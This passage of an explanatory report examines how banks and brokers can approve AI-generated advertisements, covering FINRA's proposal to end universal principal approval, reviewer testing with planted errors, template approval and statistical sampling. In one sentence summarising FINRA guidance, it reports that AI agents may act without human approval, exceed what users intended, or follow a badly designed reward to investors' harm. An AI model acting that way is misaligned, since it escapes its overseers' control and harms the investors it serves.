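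Another Anthropic study that year, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, used records of Claude Code sessions to compare new and experienced users. New users let the agent work without asking for approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. The records cannot show whether this caught more mistakes, and people who stay with a tool for hundreds of sessions may differ from beginners in other ways.

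A reviewer's judgment can also suffer from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 percent to 46 percent. If the bank's software put a green check mark beside each advertisement before the compliance officer saw it, the officer might rely on the mark more than on their own reading of the advertisement.

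More human review can make the result worse. In a simulation by Turan (2026), sending more items to a reviewer who was getting tired let more errors through. Traders who click to release each order a program proposes may have the same problem.

### Testing the reviewer

A signature doesn't show whether the signer read carefully. One way to check is to plant errors in the queue and count how many the reviewer catches. Airport security agencies do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Evans and colleagues slipped the mammograms into the screening service for the same purpose.

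Suppose the bank's staff write 50 misleading advertisements and mix them into the 10,000 variants. The compliance officer reads everything and flags 40 of the planted advertisements, a catch rate of 80 percent. The officer also flags 80 misleading advertisements that came from the generator. If the catch rate was the same for planted and generated advertisements, the generator produced about 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100 misleading advertisements, and the officer missed about 20 of them.

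This estimate is rough because only 50 advertisements were planted. An officer who catches 40 of them could have a true catch rate from about 67 to 89 percent, so between 10 and 40 misleading advertisements could remain. The bank still learns far more from it than from a signature alone. Someone who approved the whole batch at 1.2 seconds per advertisement would probably catch almost none of the planted errors, and the bank would know this before the launch.

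The test works only if the planted errors resemble the real ones. If the staff write "4 percent forever" in large letters, but the generator's actual error is leaving out the six-month condition, the test will make the officer look more careful than they are. The bank must also keep a list of the planted advertisements and remove them all before the campaign starts, so that none reach customers.

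### FINRA's plan to end universal approval

If reviewers have limited attention, a firm can save it for the outputs most likely to cause harm. FINRA proposed this in Regulatory Notice 26-14 in July 2026.

Under the FINRA proposal, each firm would write procedures that determine which categories of retail communications a principal must approve before use. The procedures would have to be reasonably designed to ensure that communications meet the content standards, which would not change. A firm that did not review everything in advance would have to train its staff in the procedures, document the training, and monitor whether staff followed them. It would also have to keep evidence that it had carried out the procedures and show it to FINRA on request.

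Firms could still require a signature on everything if they found that cheaper or more suitable. A principal would still have to approve anything the firm filed with FINRA, and retail research reports would still need approval before use. But *FINRA Seeks to Modernize Rule 2210* (Connors, Leon and colleagues, 2026) points out that a principal's approval alone would not meet the new standard, because compliance would depend on having a reasonable system of supervision.

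Under the proposal, the principal could give standing permission for a whole category of advertisements, instead of permitting a particular advertisement as under the current rule.

AI is only one of FINRA's reasons for the change. The current rule exempts interactive social media posts from advance approval but not static ones, and FINRA says this distinction has become hard to apply. For example, other users may be able to comment on a post and share it in real time even though only its author can edit it.

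FINRA would also adjust its own reviews according to risk. A new firm's first year of review would start with its first filing instead of the date its membership took effect, because many new firms wait months before filing anything, which uses up much of the year. Fund advertisements that contain the firm's own performance rankings or comparisons would no longer need to go to FINRA before use. Their noncompliance rate was about 13 percent, compared with 69 percent for first-year filings. The bank could likewise read the entire first batch from a new generator and read less once the generator had a good record.

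FINRA acknowledges that the new approval standard may reduce oversight of some communications, but it does not expect any material loss of investor protection. Its figures cannot be used to test that expectation, because they all come from a period when firms had to follow the existing approval rule. They include no similar communications sent without a principal's signature to compare with the signed ones.

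### Sorting the bank's advertisements

The FINRA proposal lists eight factors for firms to consider. The table applies them to the bank's campaign.

| Factor | The savings account campaign |
|---|---|
| Nature and complexity of the product, and the firm's familiarity with it | A simple and familiar account, but with a rate that falls after six months |
| Qualifications and experience of whoever prepared the communication | A generator wrote every variant |
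| Whether it makes a recommendation or promotes a product | Every variant promotes the account |
| Whether the product comes from an affiliate or another company | The account is the bank's own |
| Whether it appears tailored to a specific audience or person | Some variants might address retirees or students |
| Performance data, rankings or comparisons | Some variants might compare the rate with a competitor's |
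| Medium and method of distribution | Online advertisements that an optimizer distributes |
| History of problems with similar communications | None for the first batch, but 100 misleading variants for the second |

Six of the eight factors are the same for every variant because they describe the whole campaign. They would help a firm distinguish an advertisement for a complicated investment from a notice about holiday opening hours, but they are much less useful for sorting 10,000 advertisements for the same account. The other two factors vary, but they would not single out the misleading advertisements either. A variant can call the 4 percent rate permanent without comparing it with anything or addressing a particular group.

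FINRA's list is not exhaustive, so the bank could add its own factor, such as whether a variant mentions the interest rate. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 variants mention it, including all 100 misleading ones, and the rest are about the bank's app or customer service. Reading only those 2,000 would take about 33 hours instead of 167. Misleading variants would also make up 5 percent of what the compliance officer reads, up from 1 percent. If the officer behaved like the volunteers in the tool experiment, that increase alone would reduce the share of misleading variants the officer missed.

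Nobody would read the other 8,000 variants before the launch, so the bank would be relying on its sorting to catch the risky ones. A search for "4 percent" would not find an advertisement that promised "our best rate, for good" or one that showed the number only in a picture. The bank would also need to read some of the supposedly safe advertisements, to catch mistakes and check whether its sorting worked. It would need a copy of each variant that customers saw, which it might not have if a platform assembled the advertisements as pages loaded.

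### Comments on the proposal

Advertising reviewers have good reason to welcome the change. Sean Mannello, a senior advertising supervision principal at the brokerage firm Osaic, wrote in *Sean Mannello Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14* that the current rule often requires the same level of review for communications with very different levels of risk. He would concentrate review on recommendations, performance information, complex products and promotional claims. But all 10,000 of the bank's variants would still need close attention by that standard, because they promote an account.

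ICFDT, which issues credentials in derivatives trading, also supported ending mandatory approval. Its comment addressed the factor about the preparer's qualifications, and it disclosed that it would benefit from a rule that gave weight to credentials. This factor is hard to apply to a generator, which has no professional qualifications. For AI-written communications, FINRA suggests considering the qualifications of the people who supervise or validate the tool.

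Collins also generally supported the proposal, but asked FINRA to explain how it would work in practice. If an employee produces a large volume of AI-generated material, must the firm review all of it to decide which items are risky, or may it rely on a documented sampling method? In the savings account campaign, sorting saves no time if someone has to read all 10,000 variants to find the 2,000 that need reading. If the bank may sort them with software or judge the batch from a sample, it needs to know how good the method has to be. Collins asked FINRA to publish examples of acceptable supervision, including for generative AI and for communications based on approved templates.

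Some commenters wanted FINRA to focus on the system that produces the messages. They argued that checking an individual message is a sensible safeguard when a person wrote it, but that when a model has written ten thousand, a reviewer who checks one learns very little about the others. Firms should therefore test a system against a set of prohibited claims and omissions before using it, monitor its output afterward, and set thresholds for when a person must step in. People outside the department that uses the system should assess it. Banks already manage other important models this way, including ones that calculate financial risk.

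Testing the generator has considerable advantages. If tests show that the bank's generator drops the six-month condition from one in every hundred advertisements, engineers may be able to correct the fault for every future batch, whereas a reviewer who corrects one advertisement fixes only that one. Testing also does not become less reliable when someone is tired.

But testing measures how often a generator makes mistakes without identifying those in a new batch. If the engineers reduced the error rate to one in a thousand, the next 10,000 variants would still contain about ten misleading ones, and the optimizer might show one of them to most of the audience. The bank would also have to repeat the tests whenever it changed the generator or wrote a very different brief. Supervising the model can reduce the number of advertisements people need to read, but it does not mean that the bank permitted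 the misleading ones that remain.

FINRA already encourages much of this without requiring it. Its *GenAI* suggests that firms consider testing a system's accuracy and reliability, keeping logs of prompts and outputs, recording which model version they used, and having people check outputs regularly. It also warns that AI agents may act without human approval or go beyond what the user intended, and that a badly designed reward could lead an agent to make decisions that harm investors.

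Groups that speak for investors have raised related concerns in letters about other FINRA proposals. PIABA (2025), an association of lawyers who represent investors, agreed that FINRA's rules needed substantial improvement but insisted that any modernization must strengthen investor protection. NASAA (2025), which represents state securities regulators, warned about firms that adopt technology they do not fully understand or have not tested, and noted that AI systems can produce false or misleading information. A rule that lets firms decide which AI-written messages a person must read depends heavily on those firms understanding their own systems.

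These groups also objected to a separate change to Rule 2210 that would let brokers show projections of future performance to more investors. NASAA (2026) shared the concern that retail investors could misunderstand projections or rely on them too much, and PIABA opposed the change in July 2026. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator that must approve FINRA's rules, approved the change anyway, according to *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* (Almazora, 2026). If Notice 26-14 also becomes a rule, brokers will be able to make more claims about future returns and to decide which claims a principal sees in advance. Performance data is one of FINRA's eight factors, so a sensible firm would always require a signature for projections, but the rule would leave that choice to the firm.

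The existing approval requirement remains in force for now. The comment period for Notice 26-14 closed on September 11. FINRA reported in its October 12 policy agenda that it was still reviewing the comments and expected to file the proposal with the SEC in the second quarter of 2027. The SEC generally has up to 240 days after publishing a proposal to approve or reject it, so a decision could come as late as early 2028. FINRA is also preparing separate guidance on how its rules apply to AI tools, and held a discussion with interested parties in September.

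### Human review under the EU AI Act

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2026, requires publishers to disclose when AI has generated or altered text published to inform the public about matters of public interest. They don't have to disclose this if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

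A bank's advertisement for a savings account would probably fall outside this rule, but its AI-written article about how rising interest rates affect homeowners might be covered. To publish the article without a label, the bank would need both a human review and someone with editorial responsibility for it.

The article does not specify how carefully the reviewer must read. The first draft of a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in December 2025, dealt mainly with records. Publishers relying on the exemption would document who held editorial responsibility, what staff and procedures they used for the review, and when someone approved the text and in which final version. These records would make it difficult to claim a review that never happened or to swap in a different text afterward. But a reviewer who approved each text in 1.2 seconds could fill in the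 same form, so the bank would need a check such as planted errors to find out whether anyone had read the texts.

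## Approving a template

A compliance officer could approve a template and let a computer fill the slots instead of reading all 10,000 of the bank's advertisements. This is harmless enough when a slot holds a customer's name, but if it holds a sentence about the interest rate, the officer has approved the advertisements without seeing their most important part.

### What can change after a doctor signs

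Drug companies in the UK may leave very little blank in a template. The *2024 ABPI Code* (2024), administered for the industry by the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA), governs how they promote prescription medicines. They promote these medicines mostly to health professionals because the UK bans advertising them to the public.

Under Clause 8.1, a company may not issue promotional material until one person has certified its final form, "to which no subsequent amendments will be made". That person must be a UK-registered doctor or pharmacist, or a dentist if the product is only for dental use, and must not have developed the material. The certificate states that the signatory has examined the final form and believes it presents the facts about the medicine fairly and truthfully. It is valid for no more than two years. If the material is printed, someone must check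 the printed copy against the certified electronic file before the company uses it.

Read literally, the clause would rule out templates, but the PMCPA allows a few changes after certification. According to the PMCPA's *Do companies need to certify the final form of all invitations*, a company can add a name or date to a certified promotional invitation because these details are not part of the promotional material.

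Websites and other dynamic content have no single final form because their parts can appear in different arrangements. Under the code, such content must comply as a standalone item, and companies should consider the context in which it appears, but they don't have to certify each possible combination. The PMCPA's *When certifying dynamic content what should be considered by signatories?* adds that a company "is responsible for all possible viewing scenarios". A company with ten interchangeable panels on a web page is therefore responsible even for arrangements its signatory hasn't seen.

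This helps a company that rearranges certified text. It is much less clear that it helps one whose website generates a new sentence for each visitor, because nobody has certified that sentence. The PMCPA's guidance on AI, last revised in June 2025, covers using AI to review material, not to write it. Under that guidance, a company cannot meet Clause 8.1 solely by using AI.

### What a broker can update without refiling

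US brokers have more freedom to change a template. FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* lists the changes they can make to a filed template without filing it again. A typical template is a mutual fund's fact sheet, which a firm updates every quarter.

The exclusion covers "updates of more recent statistical or other non-narrative information". It also covers new narrative text, as long as it is not predictive. This text may describe market events during the period the fact sheet covers or factual changes in the fund's holdings, or it may come from the fund's SEC filings. If a firm added a paragraph on why the fund should do well next year, it would have to file the fact sheet again.

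Until 2016, a firm had to refile if it updated any of the narrative. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Partial Amendment No. 1* (2016) gives FINRA's reasons for relaxing this rule. FINRA did so only after its reviewers had seen the updates firms made. They found that factual updates of these kinds rarely posed significant risks to investors and typically met FINRA's standards, so filing them was not worthwhile.

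FINRA also lists changes too minor to require a new filing. A firm can change the color scheme, rearrange the same content for a phone screen, or replace a fund's old name with its new one.

Neither of the two filing changes in FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) concerns templates. A separate amendment on performance projections takes effect on February 1, 2027, according to FINRA's *Notices*. Even after that date, a firm that added a forecast to an old fact sheet could not rely on the exclusion for narrative updates, which does not cover predictive text.

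The exclusion exempts a firm only from FINRA's own review. Under the current rule, a principal must still approve the updated fact sheet, so the exclusion is not a precedent for letting one signature cover every later version.

Updating a figure can also make the fixed words around it false. Suppose the bank's template has the words "Our best rate this year" above a slot for the rate, and the bank pays 4 percent in January but 3 percent in June. The June version follows the template exactly and states the correct rate, but that rate is not the year's best. Before approving a slot for a number, the compliance officer should try the fixed words with several numbers.

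### 32,760 versions of one advertisement

The bank could write every line itself and leave only the arrangement to a machine, as with Google's responsive search ads. According to Google's *About responsive search ads*, an advertiser can currently supply up to 15 headlines and four descriptions, and Google tests different combinations to learn which perform best.

An advertisement can show three headlines from a set of 15 and two descriptions from a set of four. If order counts, there are 15 × 14 × 13 = 2,730 ways to choose the headlines and 4 × 3 = 12 ways to choose the descriptions. That makes 2,730 × 12 = 32,760 versions, all made from 19 short lines that fit on one page.

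The real number is higher because Google may show as few as one headline and one description. Including these shorter versions brings the total to (15 + 210 + 2,730) × (4 + 12) = 47,280. A headline may also appear at the start of a description or as a link. The preview Google shows the advertiser does not include every combination.

Google tells advertisers to make sure their lines make sense individually or in combination. Reading the lines one at a time would miss a conflict such as this one between two of the bank's headlines:

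- "No monthly fee"
- "Talk to a personal adviser"

Both headlines are true. The account has no monthly fee, and customers can talk to an adviser, but the bank charges $10 a month for the adviser. A customer who sees the two headlines together could easily conclude that the adviser is free. The pair appears in 936 of the 32,760 versions, since there are 13 choices for the remaining headline, six possible orders for the three headlines and 12 arrangements of the descriptions (13 × 6 × 12 = 936).

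The officer can find the problem by checking the lines in pairs instead of reading all 936. Nineteen lines form 19 × 18 ÷ 2 = 171 pairs, and checking each pair once covers every possible conflict between two lines. The table shows how long this would take at one minute per check, compared with more thorough methods.

| What the officer checks | Number of checks | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Each line alone | 19 | 19 minutes |
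| Every pair of lines | 171 | 2 hours 51 minutes |
| Every set of three lines that can appear together | 965 | About 16 hours |
| Every full set of five lines, ignoring order | 2,730 | 45.5 hours |
| Every full-length version, in order | 32,760 | 546 hours |

Reviewing pairs is worth the officer's time, but the bank could also shrink the template. Five headlines and two descriptions would produce only 120 full-length versions, and the officer could read all of them in two hours.

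### What a check of pairs misses

Three lines can mislead together even if every pair is fine. Suppose the bank lets each new customer choose two of three extras: free transfers abroad, free travel insurance or a $50 bonus. Each extra has its own headline. Any two headlines describe an offer a customer can get, but an advertisement showing all three promises too much. Only 72 of the 32,760 versions contain all three, but the optimizer could favor one of them because the offer looks generous.

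The order of the lines can also change their meaning. "Earn 4% interest", followed by "For your first six months" and then "No transfer fees", gives a fair idea of the account. If Google moves the middle line to the end, the six-month condition seems to apply to the transfer fees. Google may also shorten a line, usually with an ellipsis, which could cut off a condition at the end.

A missing line may be a more common danger. Suppose one headline reads "Earn 4% interest" and only one of the four descriptions explains that the rate falls after six months. The two lines pass the pair check because they are accurate together. But the headline appears in a fifth of the full-length versions, and half of those omit that description, so 3,276 versions, or one in ten, advertise the 4% rate without its main condition.

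The bank can prevent this by pinning the description, which fixes it in a chosen position. Google says lines pinned to the first or second headline position, or to the first description position, will always show. Google does not recommend pinning for most advertisers because it leaves fewer combinations to test. Advertisers can also add a legal disclaimer that Google guarantees will appear, but if the disclaimer is disapproved, the advertisement may still run without it, according to Google's *About text disclaimers for Search ads*.

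Under the drug code's simpler remedy, claims must be accurate on their own and should not generally depend on footnotes. The bank could replace its headline with "4% for six months, then 1%". This is 26 characters, within Google's limit of 30, and no rearrangement can separate the rate from its condition.

Pictures can also imply claims that a check of the text would miss. The PMCPA warns against showing children in material about a medicine not authorized for them if the picture might encourage its use in children. For the bank, an equivalent problem might be an accurate headline above a drawing of savings growing steeply for ten years.

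Finally, the same advertisement can be accurate for one reader and misleading for another. If only new customers can get the 4 percent rate, an existing customer who sees "4% for six months, then 1%" may try to move money into an account that will not pay them that rate. Checking each line and each pair of lines would not catch this, because the error is in who receives the advertisement.

### Lists and free generation

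All these problems arise with lines that someone at the bank wrote and approved. The officer can still inspect those lines, because the slots can hold only what is on the list. If the officer finds the conflict over the adviser, he or she can remove it from all 936 versions by deleting one headline.

When a generator writes its own headlines, a person who approves the template hasn't seen all the text that may run. Google's *About text customization in Search campaigns* describes a setting that writes extra headlines and descriptions using the advertiser's website, existing advertisements and keywords. Google mixes these with the advertiser's own lines and says it checks them for accuracy with its own models, but it also tells advertisers to monitor their accuracy after turning the setting on.

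The extra lines do not count toward the limits of 15 and four, according to Google's *Text customization frequently asked questions*. Adding one line to the bank's 19 creates 19 new pairs, none of which the officer has checked. Google also reviews the generated lines at least every 48 hours and replaces them as needed, so a list the officer checks on Monday may be out of date by Wednesday. The bank can see the generated lines in a report and remove any unsuitable ones, but by then customers may have seen them.

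The officer should be able to find out, before signing, what may go into the slot. Four approved headlines meet that test, and so does a date or an interest rate that software copies from a reliable record, but "a persuasive sentence about savings" does not. A finite set of options is not enough, because even a freely generated headline comes from one. Thirty characters, using only letters and spaces, allow about 10<sup>43</sup> different strings, most of them gibberish.

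An advertiser can narrow the slot with instructions. Google's *Use text guidelines with Performance Max and Search campaigns (beta)* allows up to 25 excluded words or phrases and 40 restrictions on the message. One of Google's examples requires any line promoting a discount to include "T&C apply", and the bank could similarly require any line that mentions 4 percent to mention six months. That would catch the most obvious omission, but the officer would still be approving sentences that nobody had written yet. Google also describes the feature as experimental.

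### Translation, paraphrase, pictures and age

Some slots are hard to classify because they seem to change only how the advertisement looks or sounds.

**Translation.** If a bilingual reviewer approves each translated line in advance, the slot is still a list. Five languages would mean 95 lines and 855 pairs. Translating each advertisement as it appears is free generation, even if the English original never changes. The safeguards may not work in other languages. Google warns that excluding the English word "cheap" will not keep its Japanese equivalent out of an advertisement, although its broader restrictions on the message do apply across languages. A Japanese character also counts as two toward the headline limit, so a translator who has to shorten a line may be tempted to drop the condition.

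A paraphrase of an approved line needs the same approval as a new line, because a small change in wording can change the claim. If the bank tells a generator to reword "Earn 4% for six months" without changing its meaning, the generator might produce "Earn 4% in six months." At an annual rate of 4 percent, $1,000 earns about $20 in six months, but the second version suggests $40. Neither the drug code's allowance for names and dates nor FINRA's exclusion for templates would cover rewording a promotional claim.

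Changing a plain background from blue to green resembles the color changes that FINRA considers immaterial. A background photograph may be different, because a couple outside a new house could suggest that the account will pay for one. The bank could approve colors and patterns in general and keep a list of approved photographs, but someone needs to look at each picture that a generator makes for an individual viewer.

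**Tailoring to a reader's age.** Advertising rules often call for some tailoring. The drug code requires companies to tailor material to its audience, and FINRA requires firms to provide explanations appropriate to theirs. The bank could approve one set of lines for students, another for working adults and a third for retirees. It would also have to approve the rule that decides who sees which set, because a line about a first savings account might make little sense to someone of seventy. If all three groups saw the same 19 lines, checking every pair for each group would take 513 checks, or about eight and a half hours. Google's text guidelines do not accept instructions for a particular age group, and Google advises advertisers to create a separate ad group or campaign instead. This helps the officer by replacing one complicated template with several simpler ones.

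### When approving the template is enough

Approving a template authorizes any filled version that stays within it if, before signing, the approver knew what each slot could contain and had good reason to believe that no allowed version would mislead the people likely to see it.

The officer has good reason to trust a slot filled from a list after reading the lines, checking how they combine, and making sure any required condition always appears. For a number or date, the officer needs to know how the software gets the value and have grounds to trust the record. The template alone gives the officer no comparable reason to trust a freely generated slot. In the bank's original campaign, signing the template therefore authorized the bank's name and the legal line, but not the generated headlines.

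An officer can meet the condition and still miss a problem. If the officer reads every line and every pair but overlooks the problem with the three extras, the officer has still authorized the 72 versions that show them together, because the page contained all of the words and the rule for combining them. This is like missing an error in an advertisement that one has read and signed. The generator's misleading advertisements are different because the word "permanent" was never on any page the officer saw.

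The hardest objection to answer is that this condition may favor the less accurate system. The single conflict over the adviser makes 936 of the 32,760 listed versions misleading, or 2.9 percent, compared with only 1 percent of the generator's batch. If each version had the same number of views, customers would be better off with the generator, yet on this account the officer authorized only the listed versions. A bank that cares about its customers might reasonably ask why authorization should justify showing them more misleading versions.

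It shouldn't, if those are the only choices. The bank needs to know both the error rate and the scope of the approval, which are separate facts. A list makes an error easier to remove once someone has found it, but customers may have seen the advertisement by then. If the generator makes fewer mistakes, the bank may have good reason to use it. But the bank can learn whether it does only by examining what the generator writes, not by checking the template.

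## Approving a sample

The bank can estimate how often its generator produces misleading advertisements by reading a sample. Suppose the compliance officer picks 300 of the 10,000 variants at random, reads them in five hours, finds nothing wrong and signs for the whole batch. The sample is useful evidence, but the batch could still contain about 100 misleading advertisements.

### What a clean sample proves

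Let p be the share of misleading variants in the batch. A variant picked at random is accurate with probability 1 − p, so n of them are all accurate with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The higher p is, the less likely a clean sample becomes. The usual upper limit for p is the value at which a clean sample would turn up only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

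For 300 variants, p comes to 0.99 percent, or about 100 in 10,000. A simpler formula, 3/n, gives nearly the same limit, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this formula to surgeons for samples of more than 30. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a certain complication can conclude only that the risk is probably below one in a hundred, not that it is zero.

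The table shows what the officer gains by reading more advertisements, at one minute each. The last column is for a case in which only ten of the 10,000 variants are misleading.

| Variants read | Time | Upper limit if all are accurate | Chance of finding at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 2.95% | 10% |
| 200 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 1.49% | 18% |
| 300 | 5 hours | 0.99% | 26% |
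| 1,000 | 16 hours 40 minutes | 0.30% | 65% |
| 2,590 | 43 hours 10 minutes | 0.12% | 95% |

The formula assumes an infinite batch, so it slightly overstates the limit once the officer has read a large part of the batch. This is why the officer needs to read only 2,590 variants for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the ten, although 3/n gives 3,000.

The bank's actual batch had 100 misleading variants, so a sample of 300 would contain three of them on average. If the officer found exactly three, the upper limit would be about 2.6 percent. Deleting those three would leave the other 97 in the batch.

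The 95 percent describes how often the method works, not the probability that this batch is good. Suppose the bank was 95 percent sure, from earlier batches, that its generator still misled 1 percent of the time, and thought there was a 5 percent chance that engineers had cut the rate to 0.1 percent. A clean sample of 300 has a 4.9 percent chance at the old rate and a 74 percent chance at the new one. After seeing a clean sample, the bank should still think there is about a 56 percent chance that nothing has improved. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using such earlier knowledge openly, and warns that a deliberately cautious upper limit can backfire when used in a later decision.

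This assumes that the officer recognizes every misleading advertisement in the sample. An officer who catches only 70 percent of them, like the volunteers who searched for rare tools, has shown only that the rate of faults they would notice is below 0.99 percent. The limit on the real rate is 0.99 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4 percent, so up to 142 variants could be misleading. To bring the limit back to 1 percent, the officer would have to read about 430 variants.

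### When the limit does not hold

The officer has to choose the sample at random. If the generator writes for one audience at a time, the first 300 variants might all be for students. *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941), written for the Bell telephone system, describes numbering the pieces, mixing matching chips in a bowl and drawing some out. Software does this instantly, so a manager may be tempted to draw again when a sample fails. A manager who kept taking fresh samples of 300 from the bank's batch until one came back clean would have about an even chance of succeeding within 15 tries. The bank should record every draw, including the ones that failed.

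A random sample from a finished batch supports a conclusion about that batch, even if the generator changed halfway through. It is a poor guide to later batches unless the generator and the brief stay the same. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) makes a similar assumption about factories. Its *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) covers a continuing series of batches from one producer using one process, and users must apply it to each process separately. If the generator's supplier installs a new model, the officer needs a new sample.

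People also have to agree on what counts as a fault. One officer might pass "Our best rate for new savers" and another might reject it. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, a US court ruling on using software to sort legal documents, Peck (2012) cited a study in which human reviewers agreed only about 70 to 75 percent of the time. Another study cited in the ruling attributed just 5 percent of such disagreements to borderline documents and most of the rest to human error. If the same is true of advertisements, a second reader may help more than a written definition of "misleading", though the definition will still be useful.

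Finally, the calculation counts every fault equally, whether it is a misspelled street name or a false promise of a permanent 4 percent. Manufacturers often set separate limits for major and minor faults. *Q716 Sampling Procedures* (2020), which the US defense contractor General Dynamics OTS applies to its suppliers, sets default limits of 0.40 percent for major characteristics and 0.65 percent for minor ones. Dodge and Romig thought that sampling might not be suitable for a characteristic vital to how the product works if checking every piece was feasible. By that reasoning, the officer should read every variant that mentions, say, whether the government insures the deposit.

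### Sampling what customers saw

A sample of the generator's output gives each variant the same chance of being reviewed, even if the optimizer shows one to half the audience and another to nobody.

The officer can instead sample from the record of views to estimate what customers see. A variant with half the views will then make up about half the sample. Suppose the 100 misleading variants have received 20 percent of the views. The officer would expect to find three misleading advertisements in a sample of 300 generated variants, but 60 views of misleading advertisements in a sample of 300 views. The officer may also have less to read, since the 300 views might involve only 40 different advertisements.

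The drawback of sampling views is that people have to see the advertisements first. The bank could show them to a small audience and sample those views before spending the rest of its budget, but it would have to repeat this as the optimizer moved money between variants. A sample of views will also usually miss a variant that only 20 people saw, however badly it misled them. It makes sense to sample the batch before launch and the views afterward.

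### Rare and serious faults

If only ten variants are misleading, the officer must read for 43 hours to be reasonably sure of finding at least one. Stratified sampling can greatly reduce the reading time. The officer divides the batch into groups, called strata, and samples each separately, reading more from those where a serious fault is more likely.

Suppose again that 2,000 of the 10,000 variants mention the interest rate, and that all ten misleading ones are among them. If the officer reads 250 of the 2,000 and 50 of the other 8,000, the chance of finding at least one misleading variant in the same five hours rises from 26 to 74 percent. Reading about 520 of the 2,000 would raise it to 95 percent.

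However, the officer learns little about the other 8,000 variants. If a sample of 50 from that group contains no misleading variants, the upper limit on the group's misleading share is still 5.8 percent, or about 465 advertisements. If the bank guessed wrong and all ten misleading variants were in that group, the officer would have only a 6 percent chance of finding one. The bank should therefore base the groups on evidence about where the generator goes wrong.

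The officer also has to weight each group by its size when estimating the total. If 5 of the 250 rate advertisements in the sample are misleading and none of the other 50 are, the better estimate for the batch is 2 percent of the 2,000 rate advertisements, or 40. Treating the result as 5 out of 300 would wrongly suggest 167.

### Acceptance sampling in factories

Manufacturers have been approving batches this way for about a century. Dodge and Romig's *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929) used probability theory to protect the buyer from defective batches at the lowest inspection cost. Under one of the methods in their 1941 tables, the buyer specifies the largest share of defects it will tolerate in a batch and the consumer's risk, which is the probability that a batch that bad will pass anyway. The tables set this risk at 10 percent. The producer's risk is the probability that a batch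 of the seller's normal quality will fail.

Suppose a seller's normal defect rate is 0.45 percent and the buyer tolerates up to 3 percent. For a batch of 1,000 pieces, the inspector could examine 75 and pass the batch only if all are good, or examine 170 and allow up to two defects. Both plans have a 10 percent chance of passing a batch with 3 percent defects, which is called the consumer's risk. But the first plan fails 29 percent of normal batches, and the second fails 4 percent. Since the inspector must check every remaining piece of a failed batch, the smaller sample leads to more work, an average of 340 pieces per batch instead of 205.

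Some buyers insist on samples with no defects anyway. BSI's *Combined accept-zero sampling systems and process control procedures for product acceptance* provides sampling plans for these buyers, which apply to a supplier when a contract cites the standard. "Accept-zero" means that the sample must have no defects, but the rest of the batch may still contain some.

Dodge and Romig wrote that a buyer who samples "forgoes the opportunity of assuring himself that each piece of product will conform". In return, the buyer pays less for inspection and knows how large a risk remains. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a statistics text, defines the acceptable quality level as the maximum proportion of defective components that the parties have agreed on. Passing a sampling test does not replace that agreement. According to ASTM's *Standard Practice for Sampling a Stream of Product by Attributes* (2023),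 the word "accept" in its plans does not mean that the customer has agreed to take any product, because the contract governs that decision.

The current ISO standard is meant for use over many batches. If quality falls, inspection becomes stricter and may stop altogether, while a consistently good producer can qualify for smaller samples or have some batches skipped. ISO says one purpose is to put economic and psychological pressure on the producer. If the bank could refuse to pay for a failed batch, this pressure might affect the company that sells a text generator, though not the generator itself.

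### Lawyers who sign for documents they have not read

American courts accept sampling in work much more like the bank's. During discovery, each side in a lawsuit must hand over documents the other requests, and a lawyer must sign the response. In *Da Silva Moore*, five women accused the advertising group Publicis and its public relations subsidiary, MSL, of sex discrimination. The document search covered more than three million emails.

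Peck allowed MSL to use software that learned from its lawyers' decisions about which emails were relevant. The lawyers would start with a random sample of 2,399 emails, enough to estimate a percentage to within two points at 95 percent confidence. After at least seven rounds of training, they would read another 2,399 from the emails that the software had discarded. Even if none of those were relevant, by the 3/n rule there could still be about 1,250 relevant emails in every million discarded.

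The plaintiffs argued that MSL's lawyers had to certify that the production was complete. Peck replied that with over three million emails, no lawyer could honestly do that with any search method, and that the rules did not require it. The lawyer certifies, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, that the response follows the rules and is not unreasonable. By signing, the lawyer vouches for the inquiry, and a bank officer could sign a similar statement giving the sample size, how the sample was selected and the number of faults found.

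Peck would not decide in advance how many missed emails would be too many. A single highly relevant message among the discarded emails might require retraining the software, while several that added nothing to the case might not matter.

Gilbert (2018) gave more detailed instructions in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*. A party that used software had to sample 500 of the documents marked relevant, 500 of those that human reviewers had marked irrelevant, and 2,000 of those that the software had excluded. A lawyer familiar with the case then judged all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from. Weighting the results by the size of each group gave an estimate of recall, the share of all relevant documents that the review had found.

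The order described recall of around 70 to 80 percent as consistent with an adequate review, though neither necessary nor sufficient for one. An acceptable production could therefore be missing up to three in ten relevant documents, depending on what they contained. The order also required a sample even when people had done all the reading.

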